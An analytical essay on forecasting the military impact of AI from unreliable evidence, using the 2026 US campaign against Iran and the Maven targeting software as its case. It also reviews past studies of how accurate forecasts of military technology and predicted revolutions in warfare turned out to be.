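# Forecasting the Military Impact of AI from Unreliable Evidence

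## Why evidence about military AI is thin and what a forecast must state

Military AI is software that performs perception, prediction or decision tasks for armed forces. Examples range from a program that keeps a small drone pointed at a vehicle to systems that propose hundreds of targets to a headquarters. Forecasting its impact means assigning a probability to a specific future event and later checking whether it happened. Most of the evidence for such forecasts comes from people who build, buy, use or fear the software, and outsiders can rarely check their claims when they are made.

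On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran, which the Americans named Operation Epic Fury. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) claims that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is American military software, supplied by Palantir, that merges sensor data and helps staff find and process targets.

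Defense One (2026) traced the number to fact sheets and statements from American military units, which also listed the weapons involved, including B-2 bombers and stealth fighters. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* pointed out that US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the campaign, left Maven off its fact sheets, though CENTCOM did add a line about "special capabilities we can't list here!" The credit to AI came from other sources, such as Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), which repeats a Washington Post account that attributed the pace partly to AI. In the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the attack as the culmination of months, "and in some cases, years" of planning against that set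 of targets. If planners had the list ready years earlier, the aircraft might have struck much the same places on day one without Maven.

Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how many targets staff found or processed with the software, how many the same staff would have managed without it, and how many strikes hit what the planners intended. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, spoke instead about speed, saying that AI tools turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he named no system. Faster processing increases the number of strikes only where processing was the bottleneck, and on the first day of a long-planned attack the limit may well have been aircraft and bombs.

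### What the software does

Target recognition software searches images or other sensor data for objects that its makers trained it to find. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite imagery for human analysts. Similar software inside a drone or missile can provide terminal guidance, which means steering the weapon over the last stretch to the target. It can do this even without a live link to the operator, which matters most where the enemy jams the radio.

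Systems that propose targets are used in headquarters. They combine many streams of intelligence and suggest what to attack and in what order, but a person, at least formally, makes the decision. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, describes Maven doing this in the Iran war, with Anthropic's language model Claude as a reasoning layer inside it. Israel has used systems known as Gospel and Lavender for similar work.

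Planning and logistics software gets less attention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how it might help resupply ammunition to Army units that fire artillery and rockets, and help staff plan each day's air sorties over a 72-hour cycle. In both cases CSET found that the data was a bigger problem than writing the software. Much of that data sits with individual units, in slides and home-made spreadsheets. During the Iran war, technologists built dozens of prototype apps alongside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

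### Five levels of a claim

"The military uses AI" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The system exists. American engineers have put a radar warning receiver that uses machine learning on a fighter aircraft, writes Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. One working prototype is enough to prove a claim like this.
2. Forces have fielded it in quantity. A Pentagon official put the number of Maven users above 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Contracts, deliveries and user counts can settle this.
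3. Forces use it in combat. Cooper's statement of 11 March belongs here.
4. It performs as claimed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over Iran, as reported by Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*. Conley also said that the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit had fallen from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Computer logs could confirm the seconds. The saved aircraft require an estimate of how many the enemy would otherwise have shot down.
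5. It changes the results of battles or wars. American officials believe Maven's speed let them disable Iranian forces and keep them from recovering, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nearly nine months into the war, O'Connor found Iran still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

Public discussion moves easily from the modest claims on this list to the grand ones. CSET reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps once showed that 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. The result is striking, but it covers only staff numbers in a demonstration. It doesn't compare the quality of the targets, and much besides Maven changed after 2003. Yet people readily treat it as a result about war. Cooper has made both kinds of claim. In one statement, he said AI sifts data for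 commanders. In another, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*, he said "AI war planning" allowed his forces to identify and engage targets at "the speed of thought".

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, said in the same article that a military cannot tell whether AI tools help if it does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations.

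Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a new system a 90% chance of reaching the field in quantity, an 80% chance of combat use if it does, a 50% chance of performing as claimed if forces use it, and a 20% chance of changing a campaign's result if it performs. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 7%. Someone who has good evidence that the system will be fielded, and treats that 90% as the chance that it will change a campaign's result, is off by a factor of more than ten. Some weapons skip a step, though, as when the United States used two atomic bombs in 1945 without having fielded them in quantity.

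### Who bends the evidence, and which way

Companies exaggerate their claims because they are selling something. Lin quotes Lockheed Martin describing its hypersonic missiles as "game-changing" and a BAE Systems executive who thought the electromagnetic rail gun would "revolutionize naval warfare". Newer firms, which sell weapons built around software, promise improvements within weeks. Lin observes that their confidence rests on a business model and a design philosophy, and that they have little track record so far.

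Armed services also exaggerate what AI can do when they want money, and they can point to enemy threats to support their case. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*, reports that Caine has told American forces to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them. This is a sensible planning assumption and a good argument for a bigger budget, but it is not a measurement of what any enemy can do today.

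Governments at war want to frighten enemies and reassure everyone else, so their statements are biased in two directions. Two days into the Iran campaign, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it the "most-lethal, most-complex and most-precise aerial operation in history" (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Cooper praised AI's speed but promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Statements like Hegseth's probably overstate what the technology does, and promises like Cooper's may understate how much staff rely on it. Officials also cite the war for other purposes. The Justice Department cited national security and the Iran operation when it defended AI data centres against a pollution lawsuit in Mississippi, according to Terrill (2026), *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*.

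Governments under attack also have reasons to emphasize AI's role. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that the Americans and Israelis had used AI as an instrument of aggression. A government under attack gains sympathy if the attacker's machines look reckless, and its generals may prefer to blame their losses on advanced AI rather than ordinary bombs.

Headlines by journalists and campaigners can overstate the findings beneath them. According to the headline of O'Connor's article, AI "betrayed" the war, but former officials in the article say the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), from the monitoring group Airwars, studies early American use of AI in Somalia. Its headline is that civilian harm increased when AI arrived, but the line beneath gives the weaker finding that there is no evidence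 AI reduced harm.

None of this makes a claim false, but it suggests which way the claim may be biased, and it makes statements against the speaker's interest more credible. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike, reportedly American, hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer then warned that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A drone developer has little to gain from saying so, unless the firm sells a more cautious product.

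### Optimism in American weapons buying

People can also be wrong without meaning to mislead. Lin, a physicist by training who works on security and technology at Stanford, argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that American defence officials habitually expect too much of new weapons in the short run. Lin defines excessive optimism as ignoring or playing down information that would moderate claims of future success.

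The evidence comes from past US weapons programmes. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence system. Its successor had one operational site, which opened in 1975 and closed within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun and cancelled it in 2021 because barrels wore out, the gun fired slowly and ships lacked the electrical power. A Secretary of the Air Force suggested that a laser carried on a Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine, but the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a networked family of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it.

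Lin's explanation has psychological, cultural and organisational parts. The psychological part includes the planning fallacy, in which planners estimate cost and time from the best case and neglect how similar projects went. People also ask whether they can believe welcome news, but whether they must believe unwelcome news. The cultural part is the military's "can-do" ethos, together with a popular memory of the Second World War in which radar and the atomic bomb brought victory. RAND researchers who examined Future Combat Systems found a belief that managers should stay positive to keep people motivated, and not dwell on problems. The organisational part is competition for money. A manager whose programme is cancelled early can never prove its worth, so admitting faults is risky. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a manager's optimism is sincere, and Lin argues that it hardly matters to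 them.

Lin picked the cases, mostly well-known disappointments, and did not count successes against failures, so they show that confident officials have been badly wrong but not how often. The psychology comes from general research, which Lin applies to weapons buyers largely through hypothetical examples. Officials have also underestimated technologies. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system GPS partly because its future users had not formally established a need for it; American forces now worry about depending on it too much. Lin therefore accepts Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A forecaster should discount an official's two-year promise more heavily than a twenty-year one.

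Lin finds that AI has a mixed record. One experimental algorithm had learned to recognise missiles from images of a single missile, seen at a slant by one sensor. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time and reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. That test dates from 2021 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems, but it is a good reason not to accept a program's own confidence score as evidence of performance. Lin is sceptical but still relies on vendors for evidence of success, citing a press release from the developer and a blog run by Amazon's cloud business for a missile-warning system and an aircraft-maintenance tool.

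### When states reveal and when they hide

Some of the best results are surely secret, as defenders of a disappointing record often suggest. Hegseth spoke of "classified effects" in the first days of the Iran war, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hegseth, Caine offer some details, withhold others, on Iran campaign* (2026). But classification also hides failures, and officials can choose to release a success. O'Connor reported that by late November the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike. Secrecy can also cause failure. James Holmes of the Naval War College argues in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a weapon nobody may practise with under realistic conditions is likely to underperform.

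In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long offer a theory of what governments disclose. It deals with "clandestine capabilities", which work only while the enemy is unaware of some weakness of its own. The clearest example is a secret flaw in the enemy's software. A government can't use the flaw to deter the enemy without announcing it, but the enemy would then repair it and the advantage would be gone.

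Their answer depends on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how quickly the enemy could fix the weakness.

| | Enemy can fix it quickly | Enemy needs a long time |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Mixed |
| State has other means | Mixed | Reveal |

Long explained the reasoning in an interview, International Security's *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state uses the capabilities it has. In a crisis, revealing one may gain the state only a couple of years, since the enemy can back down, repair the weakness and return. Revealing is most useful in a long-term peacetime rivalry, because the state can turn it into lasting political gains.

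The main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States had a unique ability to find them and thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness, so it kept the ability secret. The spy John Walker revealed it anyway, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles and moved their submarines to protected waters near home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability and believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. Admirals then discussed it fairly openly before Congress, hoping to persuade Moscow that it could not compete. Long judges that this worked reasonably well. The case covers one rivalry, mainly from the American side, so it is more an illustration than a test.

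Holmes adds that a state can advertise what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Announcements are even harder to interpret because a state's motives for disclosure vary. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, describes disclosures meant to lure a rival into spending on countermeasures. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists making up for weakness on the battlefield as one of three motives for disclosure in a crisis.

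The theory suggests that public announcements about military AI will cluster around capabilities an enemy cannot easily counter. Iran cannot change how fast an American staff works, so Cooper lost little by boasting of it. Recognition software is easier to defeat. Lin recounts how marines evaded one detection system by hiding under cardboard boxes and by somersaulting. A force that relies on such software has good reason to conceal which shapes and angles defeat it. An announcement is therefore some evidence that a capability exists, and stronger evidence that its owner wants others to believe it does. Silence could mean that a force is protecting a valuable but fragile capability, that a project failed, or that there was nothing to announce, so it should barely change a forecast.

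### What a forecast must state

The forecast "AI will transform targeting by 2030" cannot be proved wrong because it doesn't define what would count as transforming targeting. A usable forecast specifies the system, the force using it, the date and the level of the claim. If the claim is about performance or results, it must include a comparison, such as the same staff without the software. Every forecast also needs a resolution criterion, an observable fact chosen in advance that determines whether the forecast came true.

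Secrecy complicates that last item. A forecast might state that by the end of 2028 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, will publish a comparison showing that staff make fewer targeting errors with Maven than without it. A forecaster might think it 60% likely that Maven does reduce errors but only 10% likely that the auditors publish any such comparison. The forecast then has at most a 10% chance of coming true. If 2028 ends with no report, the forecaster has learned almost nothing about whether Maven reduces errors.

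## How accurate past forecasts of military technology were

Most people who forecast weapons in the 1990s never specified how to judge whether their forecasts came true, so researchers who checked them later had to choose a criterion. Their choices vary so much that published accuracy rates for long-range technology forecasts range from 14% to 89%. The main figure for military technology, 76%, comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott was then chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director.

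### Eighty-one statements about 2020

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American writers made many predictions about how wars would be fought in 2020. Kott and Perconti searched publications from 1990 to 2000 and kept five sources that gave a date and enough technical detail to check. These were a magazine article, a report for the think tank CSBA, the findings of an Army project called Army After Next, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer.

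From these they took 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air systems, and anything too vague or too secret to check from public sources.

Ten civilian Army scientists scored the statements independently. Each had a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, and could skip subjects outside their expertise. They gave 637 scores in total, with at least four for every statement. Scores ranged from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and most were 0 or 1. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than a simple average, giving extra weight to the judges they thought most knowledgeable and to clear published evidence.

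A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had the technology it described at technology readiness level 8, on commercial sale, or in operational use, even experimentally. Technology readiness levels rate maturity from 1 to 9. At level 8, a complete system has passed qualification tests. Level 9 requires proof in real missions.

Kott and Perconti chose this low standard deliberately. Other researchers ask whether a technology has had the predicted impact or reached the predicted level of adoption. Kott and Perconti argue that nobody can observe a weapon's impact until a war of some size breaks out. Armies also tend to wait for a military need before they buy, so a weapon may be rare in the field only because there has been peace. Kott and Perconti left out level 9 for the same reason. They write that technology and politics "deserve to be forecasted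 separately". They also found readiness easier to judge, and more objective, than adoption or impact.

That choice is sensible for a laboratory deciding what to research, but it limits the figure's use in forecasting military impact, so the 76% covers only the first of the five levels of a claim, that the system exists.

The scores differed a good deal by subject. "Line-of-sight" weapons are those whose operator can see the target directly.

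| Category | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Non-line-of-sight weapons | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Platforms (vehicles, aircraft, drones) | 19 | 0.66 |
| Line-of-sight weapons | 9 | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti grouped sensing, cyber, and command and control as information technologies, whose forecasts averaged 0.87. Forecasts for the rest, which they called physical technologies, averaged 0.65. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they counted a statement as correct if it scored at least one half. By that count, 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones were correct, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 230 tries. If half-true statements count as wrong, the totals fall to 32 and 27, and chance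 alone would produce the difference about once in 29 tries. The test assumes that the statements are independent, but several command-and-control statements describe the same idea, a live picture of the battlefield that everyone shares. The evidence for the gap is therefore somewhat weaker than these figures suggest.

The summary of *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), published by the NATO Defense College, gives accuracy as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined", the same figure as in 2018. *Betting on blue* (Connable, 2026), from the same college, argues that NATO lacks adequate methods and real-world data for forecasting what to buy, at least for land warfare. The two positions are compatible, because an analyst can be good at predicting which equipment will exist and still have little idea which of it will matter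 in a land war.

### Testing the result

Kott and Perconti removed the caveats from forecasts before scoring them. If a source had written that a technology might become available given enough progress in research, they scored the claim that it would be available by 2020. They also had to ignore the long discussion of uncertainty in O'Hanlon's book. A forecaster who gave something a 30% chance got the same mark as one who was certain, so the score doesn't measure how well forecasters judged their own uncertainty.

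The 76% figure covers only forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong. The study excluded vague statements such as "growing role of information". Much public talk about military AI is similarly vague, so the figure does not apply to it.

Some of the surviving statements were safe predictions, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", from O'Hanlon's 2000 book. Others contradicted each other. The novel put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon wrote that neither ground nor air platforms would have such guns, and the sources disagreed similarly about lasers. These two pairs make up four of the nine statements about line-of-sight weapons. At most one statement in each pair could be right, so the category could not have scored above 0.78.

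Kott and Perconti's study has no baseline, meaning the score that a lazy or random forecaster would have got on the same 81 military statements, and nobody can calculate one. They compare their result with a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which 13 of 18 thirty-year forecasts proved right. That exercise has a baseline because half of its forecasts were that something would happen and half that it would not. Someone tossing a coin would expect to get nine right, and would get 13 or more about one time in twenty.

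All ten judges worked for the Army and were told to rely on public sources even when they knew better. It is hard to say which way that pushed them, though people who spend their careers on a technology may be generous about whether it is ready. Kott and Perconti also had a stake in the answer, since a research laboratory benefits if people believe that long-range forecasts are a sound basis for spending. The 89% at the top of the range is the most vulnerable to this bias, because a laboratory's leaders will rarely conclude that the fields they fund lack promise. Kott and Perconti produced that figure themselves by counting the forecasts that pointed to active and promising areas of research, which came to 72 of 81.

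The judges scored the forecasts by 2018, two years before the deadline. That probably made the score slightly too low, because some of the predicted technologies could still have arrived in time.

Kott and Perconti's 76% accuracy figure counts forecasts that failed but not technologies that the forecasters missed, so a list can score well and still leave out the most important ones. They call this omission "far more profound" and note that a country that overlooks an important weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. Nothing on the list, for example, describes software that answers a staff officer's questions in ordinary language, which is what Claude does inside Maven.

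An average is also little help to someone choosing between forecasts. The Army After Next project expected much lighter and faster fighting vehicles, while O'Hanlon expected tanks to be no lighter than in the 1990s. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, says that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems, which it later cancelled, was decades away. That may be right, but the Army would have had to know which forecasters to believe.

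### The same forecasts under different rules

A generation earlier, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate these forecasts on a five-point scale, from 1 for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or better. A forecast that might still come true rated 3.

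About 45 of the 100 technology forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) were judged accurate. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, but no more than half in each of the other eight fields, including defence. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the four worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. Kahn and Wiener's book was published a year after the Army gave Congress assurances about its Nike-X missile defence system.

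Unlike most forecasters, Kahn and Wiener also gave some indication of how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser gives a good reason to think they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 forecasts to come true, though they may not have meant that. They called the innovations on a separate "less likely" list even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the forecasts on the main list were likelier than that. If this reading is correct, they were right about half as often as they expected.

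Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later graded the same 100 forecasts by himself. He judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close, but he gave no credit for near misses. The forecasts would have scored about 62% with half credit for near misses and 74% with full credit, which is almost exactly the score that Kott and Perconti report for a different set of forecasts.

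The lowest figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if its predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. By their count, about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones.

Under this rule, a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 looks 25 years ahead, so the technology would have to appear within seven and a half years of 2020, between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so they would count a weapon that was ready in 2005 as a success and one that arrived in 2025 as a failure. This rule would do the opposite. Kott and Perconti point out that their 76% is far higher than 14%, but the two numbers measure different things. They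 also cover different horizons, because Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

| Scorer | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | More than half true | 73% |
| Kott and Perconti | Same 81 | Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | Same 81 | At least half true | 81% |
| Kott and Perconti | Same 81 | Promising direction for research | 89% |
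| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Hines | Same 100 | Clearly happened | 49% |
| Hines | Same 100 | Happened or came close | 74% |
| Fye and colleagues | More than ten years ahead | Arrived near the stated year | 14% |

The scoring rule alone can change the measured accuracy of a set of forecasts by 16 to 25 percentage points. It doesn't fully explain why accuracy differs between lists, which also vary in subject, difficulty and selection. Forecasts about computing and information did much better than the rest under both Albright's strict rule and Kott and Perconti's lenient one, which makes that the most dependable result here.

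Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reviewed studies of old forecasts and found that past forecasters were usually too vague, seldom stated their confidence and had little incentive to be right. It then commissioned a larger check from Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to verify at least 400 old forecasts, but Open Philanthropy found those results hard to learn from as well.

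Fye and colleagues found that forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than others. Kott also took a quantitative approach, plotting weapons from the longbow to the tank by the kinetic energy each could direct at a target, per unit of time and per unit of the system's mass. This figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years since. But Kott fitted the curve to weapons that already existed, which is much easier than predicting the next one.

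### O'Hanlon's own homework

O'Hanlon is one of the few forecasters in this field to have publicly graded an old forecast. O'Hanlon's 2000 book disputed the popular idea that a revolution in military affairs, an abrupt change in how wars are won, was under way. It sorted 29 technologies by how far O'Hanlon expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to about 20%, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not attempt before. The book predicted revolutionary change only in computer hardware and software, high change in eight technologies, and moderate change in the other 19.

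In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon gives these forecasts an A-minus, "at the risk of provoking hecklers". He finds that the computer forecasts were right, as were 17 of the 19 forecasts of moderate progress. Radar and missiles did better than expected. All eight forecasts of "high" progress were wrong. Progress in robotics was revolutionary, while the other seven technologies, including laser communications, nonlethal weapons and sensors for chemical and biological agents, made only moderate progress.

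The forecasts were right on 19 of 29 technologies. Predicting "moderate" for every technology in 2000 would have been right on 24, but it would have missed computers, robotics and everything else worth forecasting. A good score therefore mostly reflects how many technologies change slowly. Ship hulls, fuels and explosives barely changed in twenty years, and predicting that counts as much as predicting the armed drone.

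The retrospective also shows a limit of readiness as a measure, since a weapon can exist and still make little difference. Kott and Perconti's list includes a high-power microwave beam weapon in its cyber and electronic warfare category. The category's eight statements average 0.94, so each must have scored at least about one half. In the same year, O'Hanlon lowered the grade for radio-frequency weapons, which include microwaves, because they had done well in laboratories but remained "of very limited capability in the field".

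O'Hanlon attributes the mistaken forecast for robotics to studying technologies one at a time. Small, cheap computers went into many kinds of machine, and the gains compounded. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces also had urgent reasons to hunt people from the air without risking pilots, and they refined armed drones in combat. O'Hanlon concludes that forecasters can often predict individual technologies, because weapons take around twenty years to develop and the work is already visible in laboratories, but that it is much harder to predict how armed forces will combine them.

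O'Hanlon's other admitted failure concerns computers. He expected their rapid progress but did not foresee how vulnerable to hacking it would make almost every weapon. The retrospective calls this vulnerability possibly the most consequential development of the period.

### What carries over to AI

Military AI is an information technology, and forecasts of information technology have been more accurate than others, the one pattern that holds up. Albright's explanation is that computing in 1967 already had a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. AI capabilities that depend mainly on cheaper computing should therefore be fairly predictable, but those that depend on something with no such trend, like the Army's scattered ammunition records, may not be.

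AI fits awkwardly into Kott and Perconti's categories. They list one statement about sensors that recognise targets under sensing, where forecasts averaged 0.95 for accuracy, and another about automated target recognition under non-line-of-sight weapons, which averaged 0.75. A gun that finds a target and fires by itself falls under line-of-sight weapons, which averaged 0.50. All three need similar software. The forecasts about physical systems also depend on a motor, barrel or airframe working, and some depend on the enemy not finding a way round the system.

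O'Hanlon's errors suggest a similar conclusion. Robotics and radar advanced more than he forecast, largely because better computing was added to existing hardware, which is also how a cheap drone acquires terminal guidance. Forecasters who study AI separately from the drones and sensors that carry it may well underestimate it. Radio communications, also an information technology, advanced less than he forecast, partly because of worries about hacking and renewed Russian and Chinese interest in electronic warfare. A smooth trend in computing is therefore a poor guide to the progress of technologies that an opponent can interfere with.

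An 80% probability is a reasonable starting point for a claim that some country will have a specified piece of recognition or planning software ready within about twenty years, and a bold claim warrants a lower one. If the forecast also names roughly when the software will arrive, the results of Fye and colleagues suggest a probability well under 50%, even for forecasts only a few years ahead. None of these studies gives a starting probability for a claim that the software will make a drone hit more targets or help an army win, because Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded such questions and the other studies did not ask them about weapons in combat.

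## What happened to predicted revolutions in warfare

Past claims that a technology will win wars can be compared with what happened. The modern series of such claims began in the late 1970s among Soviet officers who were worried about American weapons. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Assault Breaker, a project to detect tank columns far behind the front by radar and hit them within minutes. Soviet writers called such a system a "reconnaissance-strike complex". It combined wide-area sensors, automated command and precision-guided munitions, which are bombs, shells or missiles that steer themselves to their targets.

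### From Moscow to the Pentagon

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in May 1984 that such weapons would make conventional arms at least ten times more destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) collects other Soviet forecasts from the period, including that strikes would reach ten times deeper than on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, and that a single shot would have a 60 to 90% chance of destroying its target, even a moving one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* credits Ogarkov with the phrase "revolution in military affairs".

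In Washington, the idea was taken up by the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit under Andrew Marshall that compared American forces with those of rivals. Marshall recalled that his staff noticed how anxious the Soviets were and recommended investing more in the weapons the Soviets feared, to make them more anxious. In 1991 Marshall commissioned a study of whether the Soviet theorists were right. Andrew Krepinevich, his military assistant, finished it in July 1992 and concluded that they were. He published it a decade later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002).

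Krepinevich's definition requires more than new technology. Armed forces must also build it into weapons, find new ways of fighting with them, and reorganise. The forecasts were tentative, but specific enough to check:

- Military capabilities might grow tenfold or more over those of the previous 10 to 20 years.
- The change was in its early stages and could run for another one or two decades, so until about 2012.
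- Forces might strike an enemy's "jugular" at the outset, without first defeating most of its army.
- Enemies would respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming, mobile launchers and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

American planners kept the optimistic parts. Joint Vision 2010, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff published in 1996, predicted that better information would make the battlefield considerably more transparent, though not perfectly so. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the doctrine of network-centric warfare in the naval magazine *Proceedings*, arguing that linking sensors, commanders and weapons by data networks would multiply combat power. They expected units that shared one picture of the battle to coordinate themselves without waiting for orders and to act too fast for the enemy to recover.

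Joint Vision 2020, released in 2000, promised forces "preeminent in any form of conflict" and suggested that an enemy might give up after minimal resistance, according to The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon’s Joint Vision 2020*.

### Guided bombs

Krepinevich's *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2003) reviewed progress and gave the share of American bombs that were precision-guided in four campaigns.

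| Campaign | Guided share |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 7% |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | About 30% |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | Roughly 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 70% |

The United States adopted guided bombs as forecast. Their share of the bombs its aircraft dropped rose tenfold in twelve years, but military effectiveness did not necessarily rise as much.

The change looks slower if measured from when the weapons first worked. Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and about half were direct hits. Yet the service did not fully embrace them until 1991. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, attributes the delay partly to weather, since the laser needed clear air, and partly to a fighter community that prized skill at dive-bombing. Submariners took up homing torpedoes within a few years of the Second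 World War, because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submarine manoeuvring at depth. Tank crews still rely on cannon, which hit well enough. Watts argues that forces adopt guidance early where nothing else works, and that habit matters most where they already have an effective alternative. It is therefore useful to ask whether existing methods already do the job of any AI system a military is expected to want.

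Long-range precision strike spread to other countries much more slowly than forecast. In 1993 Marshall expected it to become "the dominant operational approach" for major powers, and many American observers assumed it would spread quickly. Twenty years later, Watts found that it was still almost an American monopoly. One reason was cost. Only the United States had paid to keep a constellation of navigation satellites working worldwide, and rivals found the whole precision-strike system much harder to copy than the armoured divisions of 1940.

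The predicted revolutions partly arrived. Krepinevich warned in 2003 that missiles would let even small states attack the air bases and ports American forces depend on, and that securing narrow waters might be hardest in the Persian Gulf. The Iranian attacks that O'Connor described in 2026 confirmed the warning, but Krepinevich gave no date, and a forecaster who had expected it to come true by 2010 would have been wrong.

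The predictions about victory did worse. By 2003 American forces could attack a newly located target within hours, sometimes minutes. They used that speed to strike a bunker and a restaurant where they believed Saddam Hussein was. He survived, and his government fell only after armoured columns drove into Baghdad. Many Iraqi soldiers did go home without fighting, much as Joint Vision 2020 had suggested. But the insurgency that followed lasted years, and in Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

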